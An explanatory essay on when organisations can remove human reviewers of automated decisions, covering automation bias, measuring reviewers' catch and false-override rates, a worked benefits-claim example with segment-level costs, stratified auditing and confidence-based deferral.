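# Human Review of Automated Decisions: When Reviewers Can Be Removed, and Why to Decide Segment by Segment

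## What human reviewers add to automated decisions, and how review fails

In human review of automated decisions, a person examines what a computer system has decided and can change it. Welfare agencies use such systems to calculate benefits, hospitals to read scans, insurers to settle claims, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. Some systems apply rules that programmers wrote, while others are machine-learning models, which use statistical patterns from past cases. An automated decision is any output from these systems that settles a case by itself or reaches a human decision-maker as a recommendation.

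Reviewers cost money and slow decisions down, so organisations that automate eventually ask whether they still need them. A single answer for all cases is rarely right, because a system can be excellent on one group of cases and poor on another. A segment is a group of cases that the organisation defines before the decision, such as an age band, a drug class or a type of income. The answer can also differ by error type, since wrongful approvals and wrongful denials harm different people and have different consequences. Organisations therefore need to ask what evidence would justify removing the reviewer for a given segment and error type, which depends first on what the reviewer was contributing there.

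### Where a person can stand

| Position | When the person looks | Which cases the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Before the decision takes effect | Every case, or those the machine passes on |
| Retrospective review | After the decision has taken effect | Every case, or a selection |
| Audit sample | Before or after | A random share |
| Appeal | After the affected person objects | Contested cases only |

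Only prior review can reliably stop a wrong decision before it does harm. A retrospective reviewer can restore a benefit but cannot undo the months someone spent without it. Audit samples are used mainly to track the machine's error rate. If reviewers find 8 errors in 400 decisions drawn at random, the best estimate of the error rate is 2 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 1 and 4 per cent. Appeals cannot be used to estimate that rate, because hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too generous, and many people wronged by an automated decision lack the knowledge or the means to ask for a human, as Green (2021) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*.

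Prior review need not cover every decision. Many models attach a confidence score to each output, and an organisation can set a confidence threshold above which the model decides alone. The rule that sends the remaining cases to people is called a deferral rule. It saves a good deal of labour, but reviewers never see the errors that the model makes with high confidence.

### The case for keeping reviewers

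Human reviewers can have information that an automated system lacks. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how regulation places people inside automated systems, gives the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a practising Jehovah's Witness. A physician who knows the patient can correct the estimate. If physicians review only a sample of cases, patients outside the sample lose this benefit, because the missing fact is specific to the patient and no one else will supply it.

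Another argument for human review is that people and machines make different mistakes. Suppose the machine and the reviewer each err in one case out of ten, and their errors are independent. Both will then be wrong in only one case out of a hundred, and disagreement between them will expose the other errors. But a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first is no longer independent of it, so this calculation no longer holds. Reviewing only a sample of cases keeps part of the benefit. Errors in the unreviewed cases go uncorrected, but developers can learn from the sample which kinds of case the machine gets wrong.

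Reviewers also notice failures that no one anticipated. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov went against his orders and correctly judged that an early-warning system's report of American missiles was a false alarm. A more ordinary example is drift, a change in the cases or in the world that makes earlier measurements of accuracy unreliable. Reviewers who check only a sample of decisions can still notice some of these failures, but later. With a 1 per cent sample, a new kind of error will affect a hundred people on average before a reviewer sees the first instance.

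The last two arguments for human review have less to do with accuracy. They are that somebody should answer for the result, and that the affected person should be able to contest it before a human who can give reasons. Both aims can still be met when reviewers check only a sample of decisions. Responsibility then moves from the case reviewer to whoever decided how much to sample and what to do with the findings, which may well be a better place for it. People can contest decisions if there is a working appeal route, and an organisation can keep one whatever it does about routine checks.

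Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles for the human in all, including some less respectable ones. A person may be there to slow the system down, to save a job, to show that somebody has done something about the risks, or to take the blame when the system fails. They warn that people who want to protect jobs often argue instead that humans are needed to catch errors. They advise stating the role openly because each one requires different powers. A person who is supposed to correct errors must be able to change the result, while a person who only explains the decision needs to understand it but does not need a veto.

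### How review fails

The best-documented failure is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It produces errors of commission, in which the reviewer follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which the reviewer does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Green's literature review finds that experts are susceptible too, and that training and explicit instructions to verify reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. In one London trial of live facial recognition, police officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

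Small obstacles to correcting errors make review less effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of AI, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they held a more favourable view of AI. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's signature for every override. That rule may well prevent careless changes, but this evidence suggests it will also discourage good corrections.

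It is less clear how far automation bias extends to professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them problems in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar difference. Members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 per cent of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 per cent. The cadets were no more likely than the public to accept correct advice, and the study could not detect errors of omission. Expertise and a stake in the result therefore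 probably reduce the bias, but participants in these studies judged a limited number of cases and did not have a queue of others waiting.

A queue brings two further problems. The first is that the reviewer's job gets duller as the machine gets better. At an error rate of one in 200, a reviewer sees 199 sound decisions for every bad one, and people are known to be bad at staying vigilant for long periods. The second is that an organisation buys a machine because it outperforms the staff, and then asks the staff to supervise it. The engineering literature calls this predicament the "ironies of automation", after a 1983 article by Lisanne Bainbridge on which both Green and Crootof and colleagues draw.

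The other problem is volume, which is unusually well recorded in software development. Programmers submit changes to shared code as "pull requests", which colleagues normally examine before the change goes in, so this is effectively prior review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, first released in July 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI tools. By the end of the study, AI accounted for about 90 per cent of pull requests. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen to 1.5 times its level then, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

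| Measure at the company | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. There is no sign that reviewers scrutinised AI-written work less. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those the company labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9 per cent more comments. Reviewers had too many pull requests to handle, and late in the period the company began approving some automatically.

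With fewer reviews, the share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since reversals don't capture latent defects, security incidents or code that has become hard to maintain. Either the old reviews had been catching little, or the harm has not shown up in the company's data. He and colleagues cannot tell which is true, because nobody measured what the reviewers had been catching before.

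Public code shows similar gaps in review, though the causes are less clear. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61 per cent of the pull requests that AI agents had written in popular repositories, though it notes that a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record. In the repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a review rate of about 80 per cent for changes without signs of AI, and typically about 8 points lower for changes with such signs. That difference disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific accounts produce it.

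Reviewers can also fail even when they pay attention. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who can only answer that the computer will not allow it. Review is nominal when it exists on paper but the reviewer has too little time, information or authority to change the result. Critics have accused American health insurers, among others, of this. Reviewers also lose skills they do not use. A reviewer who spends three years approving a machine's work misses three years of practice at deciding such cases unaided, and the cases that still need a person tend to be the hard ones. Green and Crootof and colleagues both report this loss from earlier research but did not measure it themselves, so how fast it happens in an office or a clinic remains an open question.

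### What experiments on people with AI have found

Even so, a human and a machine together might do better than either alone. Among earlier studies, the broadest test of this is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments. For *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

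On the measures that the experimenters chose, human-AI combinations did much better on average than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the better of the two, the combinations showed a loss of 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. They showed a gain of 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but this was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

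The split that bears most on review concerns who was better to begin with. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI alone outperformed the people, adding them dragged the result below what the machine had achieved (g = −0.54). One team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, show the pattern in plain percentages:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
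|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine. Explanations of the AI's output, displays of its confidence, and the type of participant made no significant difference. The result for participant type seems to conflict with the claim that experts resist automation bias, but a reviewer may resist bad advice and still lose accuracy by rejecting good advice.

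In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Prior review has the same structure, so the finding transfers to it better than most laboratory results do. However, results varied enormously between experiments, and average scores are a poor guide to rare errors with terrible consequences. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers and found that most of the experiments never told participants how their decisions had turned out. Human–AI combinations performed somewhat better in the experiments that did. This result is tentative, but an organisation can act on it by telling its reviewers what became of their cases.

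Newer systems have not reversed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated follow-up to the 2024 meta-analysis, finds that combinations of people and systems outperform people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes) but do worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, from 171 effect sizes). The confidence intervals of the two meta-analyses overlap, so the new result replicates the loss but does not show that it has grown.

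Giving a person the final decision will probably reduce accuracy in segments where the machine already outperforms the reviewers, but human review is worth keeping where the reviewers are better. An organisation does not know which segments are which if it has never measured how well its reviewers decide without seeing the machine's answer.

### Whether to require a reviewer, or to regulate the whole system

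Many laws and guidelines require human involvement without that measurement. Green surveyed 41 such documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as European data-protection law does; others require that officials keep their discretion, or that human involvement be "meaningful". His first objection is that, on the evidence, people cannot reliably do what these rules require. They accept bad recommendations, and when they override the machine, they tend to make the decision worse.

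A second objection is that if human review does not work, a rule that relies on it gives false comfort and makes a flawed system easier to adopt. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court was concerned about errors and bias in the score but relied on the judge's discretion to address them. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because the score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

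Human review also makes it easy to blame the reviewer when a system fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false facial-recognition match, the software companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the people who bought the system and put it into service mainly responsible.

He proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision at all, show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work, and win public approval before it starts using the algorithm. His scheme permits decisions made mostly or wholly by machine where they need little individual discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, but permits none where discretion matters a great deal and the algorithm is poor.

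Crootof and colleagues accept most of Green's evidence, and their reply is about what follows from it. They argue that policymakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineers' abbreviation for "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in the machine, add a human with the matching strength, and assume that the strengths will add up. In practice, the human and the machine each change how the other performs. In 2017, for example, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The ship's new touchscreen navigation system had let steering control pass between stations without the helmsmen noticing, because the on-screen notice was too small. The navy charged the captain with homicide and went on installing a modified version of the system.

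Regulation should therefore cover the human and the machine together, including the screen, the training, the staffing and the plan for failure. American railway rules already do this for automatic train control. They require designers to keep the operator actively involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, to give timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why, and to record their assumptions about human performance so that these can be checked against experience. Crootof and colleagues concede that such regulation is expensive and comes from fields where failures kill people. They also hold that a human may deserve a place for reasons other than accuracy, especially where a decision affects a person's dignity, as sentencing does. Green's evidence on overrides does not address that argument. But an agency that says it keeps reviewers to catch errors should give some proof that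 they do, which an appeal to dignity cannot provide.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

The most common statistic, the share of machine decisions that reviewers change, is close to useless by itself, because a low figure may mean either that the machine is excellent or that the reviewer is inattentive. Some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that no human is really deciding, but a target for disagreement would only make reviewers change more decisions, without making them review more carefully.

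A planted-error test is more informative. The organisation takes past cases with known correct answers, attaches a wrong machine decision to each, slips them into the ordinary queue and counts how many the reviewers correct. It withdraws the planted cases before they can affect anyone. If reviewers correct 120 out of 200, their catch rate is 60 per cent, give or take 7 percentage points.

The catch rate needs to be read alongside the rate of false overrides, in which a reviewer changes a correct decision. Suppose the machine gets 100 of 10,000 cases wrong. At a catch rate of 60 per cent, reviewers correct 60 of those errors. If they also change just 1 per cent of the 9,900 correct decisions, they add 99 new errors, and the organisation ends up with 139 mistakes instead of 100. Review may still be worthwhile if the 60 errors were grave and the 99 are trivial. The organisation can find false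 overrides by having a second group of people decide a random sample of cases without seeing either the machine's answer or the first reviewer's. This also shows how accurate people are on their own.

Time per case is the easiest check. If a file takes four minutes to read and reviewers close one every minute, the review is nominal and no further test is necessary. But long times are little proof of careful review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to approval, during a period when the share of changes with a written human comment fell by almost half.

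Planted errors also have weaknesses. They make errors more common than usual, which keeps reviewers more alert and inflates the measured catch rate. The added alertness is also a reason an organisation may want to plant errors permanently. Planted errors test only for failures that somebody has already imagined, so they cannot replace a random audit. The overall catch rate can also hide differences between types of error. For example, a rate of 60 per cent over 200 planted errors might consist of 85 out of 100 wrongful approvals and 35 out of 100 wrongful denials.

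## Why one overall accuracy figure cannot settle the question: a worked example

An overall accuracy figure can mislead in the same way as an overall catch rate, because a good average may include a group of cases that the machine handles badly. In an invented example, an agency's system decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and gets 98 per cent of them right. That 98 per cent is the system's pooled performance, its accuracy across all segments together. People check every decision before it takes effect, and the agency wants to know whether they can stop. The same arithmetic applies to scans, prescriptions and insurance claims.

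### What reviewing one claim is worth

With a price on each kind of mistake and on staff time, the catch rate and the false-override rate give the net value of reviewing one claim:

> (error rate × catch rate × loss per machine error) − ((1 − error rate) × false-override rate × loss per false override) − cost of the review

Suppose, as before, that reviewers catch 60 per cent of the machine's errors and wrongly change 1 per cent of its correct decisions. Any wrong decision costs $500, whoever makes it, and each review costs $4 in staff time. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the reviewers' corrections are worth $6.00 per claim (0.02 × 0.60 × 500) and their false overrides cost $4.90 (0.98 × 0.01 × 500). After staff time, the agency loses $2.90 on each review, or $290,000 a year, so it should stop reviewing claims if it goes by the pooled figure. Reviews break even at an error rate of 2.95 per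 cent.

To fill in this formula, an agency needs records of how reviewers handled the machine's outputs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads invoices and bank statements, recommends separately counting the machine errors that reviewers correct, the machine errors they accept, the correct outputs they needlessly change and the ambiguous cases they pass on.

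The catch rate and the cost also depend on how the agency organises the work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates prior review in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. In the simulation, a reviewer who searches one part of a file, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and has a 50 per cent chance of correcting the errors there. A reviewer who follows up a discrepancy flagged by an AI system takes 5 minutes. Four in five flags identify real errors, and reviewers correct 80 per cent of those. Under these assumptions, choosing files by a statistical risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining risk scores with flags. The size of this advantage depends on assumptions that no agency has yet confirmed, and a flag cannot reveal income that an applicant never disclosed. The simulated reviewers also never change a correct decision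 to a wrong one, which makes both methods look better than they would be in an office.

### The same claims in three segments

Most of the agency's claims come from wage earners. A smaller number come from self-employed people, and a few rely on foreign documents. The table assumes reviewers perform equally well in all three segments.

| Segment | Claims | Error rate | Errors without review | Errors if people review every claim | Value of one review |
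|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage earners | 90,000 | 1.2% | 1,080 | 1,321 | −$5.34 |
| Self-employed | 8,000 | 6% | 480 | 267 | +$9.30 |
| Foreign documents | 2,000 | 22% | 440 | 192 | +$58.10 |
| All claims | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 1,780 | −$2.90 |

Reviewing every claim reduces total errors, but the agency spends $400,000 on staff time to avoid 220 errors worth $110,000. Among wage earners, review adds errors, because reviewers correct 648 and introduce 889. Reviewing only the two smaller segments leaves 1,539 errors, fewer than reviewing every claim, and saves the agency $190,600 compared with no review. An agency that relied on the pooled figure would remove review from those two segments as well, even though it saves money there.

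Pooling can also lead an agency to keep reviewers it should remove. If reviewers wrongly changed only 0.3 per cent of correct decisions, the average review would be worth $0.53. The agency would then keep reviewing everything, although each review of a wage earner's claim would still lose $1.88.

The assumption of equal catch rates matters more in some segments than in others. Reviewers may well be worse at checking foreign documents than payslips, but reviewing claims with foreign documents pays for itself at any catch rate above 7 per cent. For self-employed claimants, review pays for itself only above 29 per cent, so the agency should measure the catch rate in that segment before relying on the +$9.30 figure.

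A pooled error rate may also affect how reviewers work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed another model's drafts. A full check took 27 minutes and an uncaught error wasted 10 hours, so a full check saved time only when the error rate was above 4.5 per cent. When the reviewing model knew the true rate, it almost always checked either everything or nothing, switching near the break-even point. The experiment involved no people, but a reviewer who behaved like this and knew only the 2 per cent average would skip the foreign documents too.

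### Wrongful denials and wrongful approvals

The example has so far assumed that every mistake costs $500. But a family that wrongly loses its benefit may be unable to pay its rent, while a wrongful approval costs the agency some money. Suppose that a wrongful denial costs $2,000 and a wrongful approval $200. The system denies 9,000 of the wage earners' claims, 6 per cent of them wrongly, and approves 81,000, 0.67 per cent of them wrongly, so each group contains 540 errors.

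| Wage earners' claims | Value of corrections | Cost of false overrides | Review cost | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | $72.00 | $1.88 | $4.00 | about +$66 |
| Approvals | $0.80 | $19.87 | $4.00 | about −$23 |

The two kinds of review differ so much partly because a reviewer who wrongly changes a denial produces a cheap wrongful approval, while one who wrongly changes an approval produces an expensive wrongful denial. Reviewing all the denials is worth about $595,000 a year. That is more than three times what the two smaller segments yielded under equal losses, and it comes from a segment that seemed to need no reviewers. Even if reviewers caught far fewer wrongful denials, only 35 per cent, each review of a denial would still be worth about $36.

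The two losses are value judgements, and the agency has a stake in them because it pays for wrongful approvals, while claimants bear most of the harm from wrongful denials. The judgement need not be precise in this example, because reviewing denials is worthwhile as long as the agency puts the loss from a wrongful denial above $163, which is less than the loss it assigns to a wrongful approval.

Official performance measures often combine errors in both directions. The SNAP payment error rate, which Chohlas-Wood uses as the target for review, adds overpayments and underpayments together as a share of all benefits. From October 2027, a state with a rate of 6 per cent or more must pay at least 5 per cent of its benefit costs. Correcting a dollar of overpayment improves the rate as much as correcting a dollar of underpayment. Auditors sample only households that receive benefits, so a family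 that the state wrongly turned away does not affect the rate. Lonkar objects to similar averages in document reading, where the usual measure gives a misread letter in a paragraph the same weight as a misplaced decimal point in a payment. Lonkar proposes a separate limit for each critical kind of error, so that a good average elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it.

### How many cases it takes to clear a segment

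The example treats the error rates as known, but an agency has to estimate them by having people establish the right answer for a sample of claims. That is not always possible. For instance, nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have returned for trial.

Even a sample with no errors leaves some doubt about the true error rate. If that rate is p, the chance that n random claims contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For all but very small samples this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a sample of 1,000 claims contains no errors, the true rate could therefore plausibly be as high as about 0.3 per cent, and with 100 claims it could be about 3 per cent.

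A random sample of 1,000 claims can place the agency's pooled error rate between roughly 1 and 3 per cent, but it includes only about 20 claims with foreign documents. If all 20 were right, the error rate in that segment could still be as high as 14 per cent, nearly five times the break-even rate. More probably, four or five would be wrong. Four errors would put the rate between about 6 and 44 per cent, which would reveal a problem but is too wide a range to measure it precisely. The sample also includes about 80 claims from self-employed people. If all 80 were right, their error rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent, which is also above break-even. This sample therefore could not justify removing reviewers from either of these smaller segments, even if it contained no errors in them.

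A larger random sample can make an audit more likely to pass a system that fails too often in one group. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated a system that must keep its failure rate below 5 per cent. It fails in 15 per cent of cases from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the total, and in 2 per cent of all other cases. An audit of 400 random cases passes this system 80 per cent of the time, and an audit of 1,600 passes it almost always, because the larger audit estimates the average failure rate more precisely and that average is within the limit. If other cases still fail 2 per cent of the time, any group smaller than about 23 per cent of the total can have a 15 per cent failure rate without pushing the average over the limit. An auditor needs 312 cases from a group to have a good chance of clearing it when its performance is acceptable. A random sample would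 need 15,600 cases to include that many from a group with a 2 per cent share.

The remedy is stratified sampling, in which the auditor draws a set number of cases from each segment. An agency that records which claims rest on foreign documents can pull 312 of them directly. To calculate an overall figure, it then has to weight each segment by its true size, because equal samples from the three segments in the example would give an unweighted error rate of 9.7 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

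To show with 95 per cent confidence that a segment's error rate is below the break-even rate of 2.95 per cent, the agency needs a sample of 101 claims with no errors, about 160 with one error or about 210 with two. It should plan to sample more than 101 claims, because even if a segment's true error rate were 1 per cent, a sample of that size would be free of errors only 36 per cent of the time.

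### Many segments and small ones

Testing many segments raises the chance that one will pass by luck. If an agency tests twenty segments at 95 per cent confidence, and all twenty are exactly at the break-even rate, the chance that at least one will pass is 64 per cent. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5 per cent by the number of tests. Each of the twenty segments then has to pass at 99.75 per cent confidence, and the smallest sample that can pass, one with no errors, rises from about 100 claims to about 200. An agency can manage that for one segment, but testing all twenty requires people to decide roughly 4,000 claims carefully.

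As segments are divided more finely, fewer of them have enough cases. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) calculated that, in a clinical dataset, 75 per cent of patient groups defined by one characteristic were large enough for a reliable comparison of two models. The share fell to 31.3 per cent with two characteristics and to zero with three. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how large a disparity in a group's results must be for a test to detect discrimination against it, and notes that even an extreme disparity may prove nothing in a group of only a few people.

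One option is to draw on a larger group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) settles predictions for very small groups by keeping them consistent with the broader groups they belong to. This works when the small group resembles the larger one, which is often uncertain. Judging foreign-document claims by the record of all claims would simply give the 2 per cent figure again. Waiting for more cases from the segment itself is safer. Reviewers examine every claim in the segment anyway while the question is open, so 2,000 claims a year yield 200 cases in a little over five weeks, provided that somebody independently establishes the right answers.

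Splitting a segment is worthwhile if one part's error rate might be above the break-even rate and the other's below it. Dividing foreign documents by country would not change the decision if every country's error rate were between 15 and 30 per cent. Separating wage earners' denials from their approvals changes the decision for 9,000 people. The agency should also fix the segments before it sees the results, because afterwards it can nearly always find some group in which the machine happened to make no mistakes.

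### Who has to prove what

A statistical test needs a starting assumption, and when data are scarce, that assumption usually determines the result. In the procedure from *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), the auditor assumes that a model performs well in every group above a minimum size and looks for evidence against this. An agency could equally assume that its system performs badly in each segment until the data show otherwise.

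The 80 claims from self-employed people show why this choice matters. Their true error rate is 6 per cent, about twice the break-even rate, so review is worth keeping. If the objectors have to prove that the rate is above break-even, they need to find at least six errors among the 80 claims. They will find that many only about 35 per cent of the time, and the agency will remove the reviewers the other 65 per cent of the time. If the agency has to prove that the rate is below break-even, it cannot do so with only 80 claims, so the reviewers stay.

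The effect of correcting for multiple testing depends on the same choice. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares a medical model's accuracy in each patient group with its accuracy in everyone else, and uses the Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms. The correction also makes a badly served group harder to find, but when an agency has to clear each segment, it makes reviewers harder to remove.

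The organisation is better placed to carry the burden of proof. It holds the files, decides how many cases to check and keeps the savings, while a claimant sees one decision. Having to prove that a segment is safe also gives the organisation a reason to collect more data, whereas it would do better by collecting less if others had to prove that the segment was unsafe. deVadoss proposes a similar division of labour, in which the regulator fixes the list of groups, the organisation pays for a stratified audit and an independent party judges the sampled cases. Medical trials already have a standard of this kind, called non-inferiority, which requires evidence that a new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

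Under this rule, reviewers stay in some segments where they do harm, as they do among wage earners in the example, until the agency has enough data to remove them. Collecting that data takes a few weeks for large segments but may take years for very small ones, and by then drift may have made the early cases irrelevant. An agency could reasonably accept weaker proof where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse.

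### Confidence thresholds and deferral

Segments group claims by facts that the agency knows in advance, whereas a confidence threshold sorts them individually. The cost formula can set this threshold. If reviews are worth their cost above an error rate of 2.95 per cent, a person should review every claim on which the model's confidence is below 97.05 per cent. Lonkar derives an equivalent rule, in which review is worth its cost when confidence is below 1 minus the sum of the error rate that remains after review and the ratio of review cost to loss.

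When losses are unequal, each decision needs its own threshold. With the losses given for wage earners, the agency should send a denial for human review whenever confidence is below about 99.5 per cent, but an approval only when it is below about 83 per cent. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) work through a similar case in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, using a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assign a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review. If the expert is always right, they should review a "safe" prediction when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 per cent, and a "too warm" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33 per cent.

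The agency may not have enough staff time to review every claim that the formula would send to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds. The machine accepts cases that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and leaves the rest to people. The organisation chooses the pair of thresholds that gives the most correct decisions within its review budget. Where losses differ, Yu and colleagues prove that a limited budget should go to the cases with the largest expected saving, which are not always those with the least certain predictions.

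All of these rules start from the machine's chance of error, but the reviewer's chance of error matters too. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) tests a method that uses both on photographs of the retina, which doctors check for damage caused by diabetes. Several doctors had graded each test image independently, and a panel had settled the right answer through discussion. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5 per cent of the time and the algorithm about 4 per cent, so a simple comparison favoured full automation. But on about 5 per cent of the images, the doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm.

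Raghu and colleagues trained two more models, one to predict the algorithm's error on each image and one to predict the doctors' error. They ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions, gave the algorithm those where its predicted advantage was greatest, and divided the doctors' time among the rest, so that several doctors could grade each difficult image. The error rate fell to about 3.5 per cent. The algorithm made no errors on the 35 per cent of images where it was most certain, and ranking the images with the two models raised this error-free share to 44 per cent.

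The improvement comes partly from giving people the images that suit them and partly from giving those images more attention. An organisation that automates the easy cases and cuts its staff in proportion will get only the first benefit. The doctors graded without seeing the algorithm's answer, so automation bias could not affect them. The 3.5 per cent figure may be slightly optimistic, because Raghu and colleagues tried many ways of dividing the work and reported the best. Finding no errors in a subset also does not prove that its true error rate is zero. If it contained 300 images, for example, the true rate could still be 1 per cent.

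Computer scientists call this family of methods learning to defer. The older approach, a plain confidence threshold, dates to C. K. Chow's work in 1970. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with the newer approach, which includes the expert's decisions in the loss that the system learns to minimise. The system can then keep a case it is unsure about when the expert would probably do no better.

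A more elaborate method can do worse than a simple one. Yu and colleagues compared Chow's simple rule with an estimator that combined six kinds of evidence about the model's uncertainty. The estimator was slightly better at ranking cases by their risk of error, but its total cost was 0.567 per day against 0.416 for the simple rule, and it sent 44 per cent of days to the expert instead of 31 per cent. The threshold for safe predictions was so low that the estimator had to estimate risks of around 1 per cent accurately, and it had only 1,195 days of data to learn from. Yu and colleagues also show that deferral improves accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the model on the cases it passes to them, which in their data meant being right about 93 per cent of the time. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, a safety check flagged the conditions as unfamiliar and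 sent every case to the expert. Sending every case to the expert had the lowest total cost at eight of those stations, but only on the assumption that experts never err and always have time.

Deferral also affects what an organisation can learn. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that improves its deferral rule from experts' answers while the experts work through a queue. The system receives answers only for the cases it defers, so once it stops sending a certain kind of claim to people, it gets no further information about its errors on those claims unless the organisation keeps an audit sample.

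### Confident errors in particular groups

A confidence threshold protects people only if the machine's confidence is low when its answer is wrong. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts. In each, the models had learned to rely on an irrelevant feature that usually accompanied the right answer. One task was to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

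Jones and colleagues gradually raised the threshold, so the models declined more cases. Average accuracy rose in all five collections, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved much less or got worse. On a language task, when the model answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent in the second-worst. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose, because the model's most confident answers in that group were the most likely to be wrong.

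The benefits agency could have the same problem. Suppose the model is more than 97.05 per cent confident on 1,200 of the 2,000 foreign-document claims, and 300 of these are wrong. The threshold then sends reviewers the other 800 claims, which contain only 140 of the segment's 440 errors. The error rate among the unreviewed claims is 25 per cent, higher than the 22 per cent for the whole segment. The agency's overall figures still improve, because the threshold works well for everyone else.

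Jones and colleagues reduced the gap considerably by training the models to do as well as possible on the worst group instead of on average. Accuracy in the worst group then rose as the models declined more cases. This method requires group labels in the training data, so it cannot help a group that nobody has thought of.

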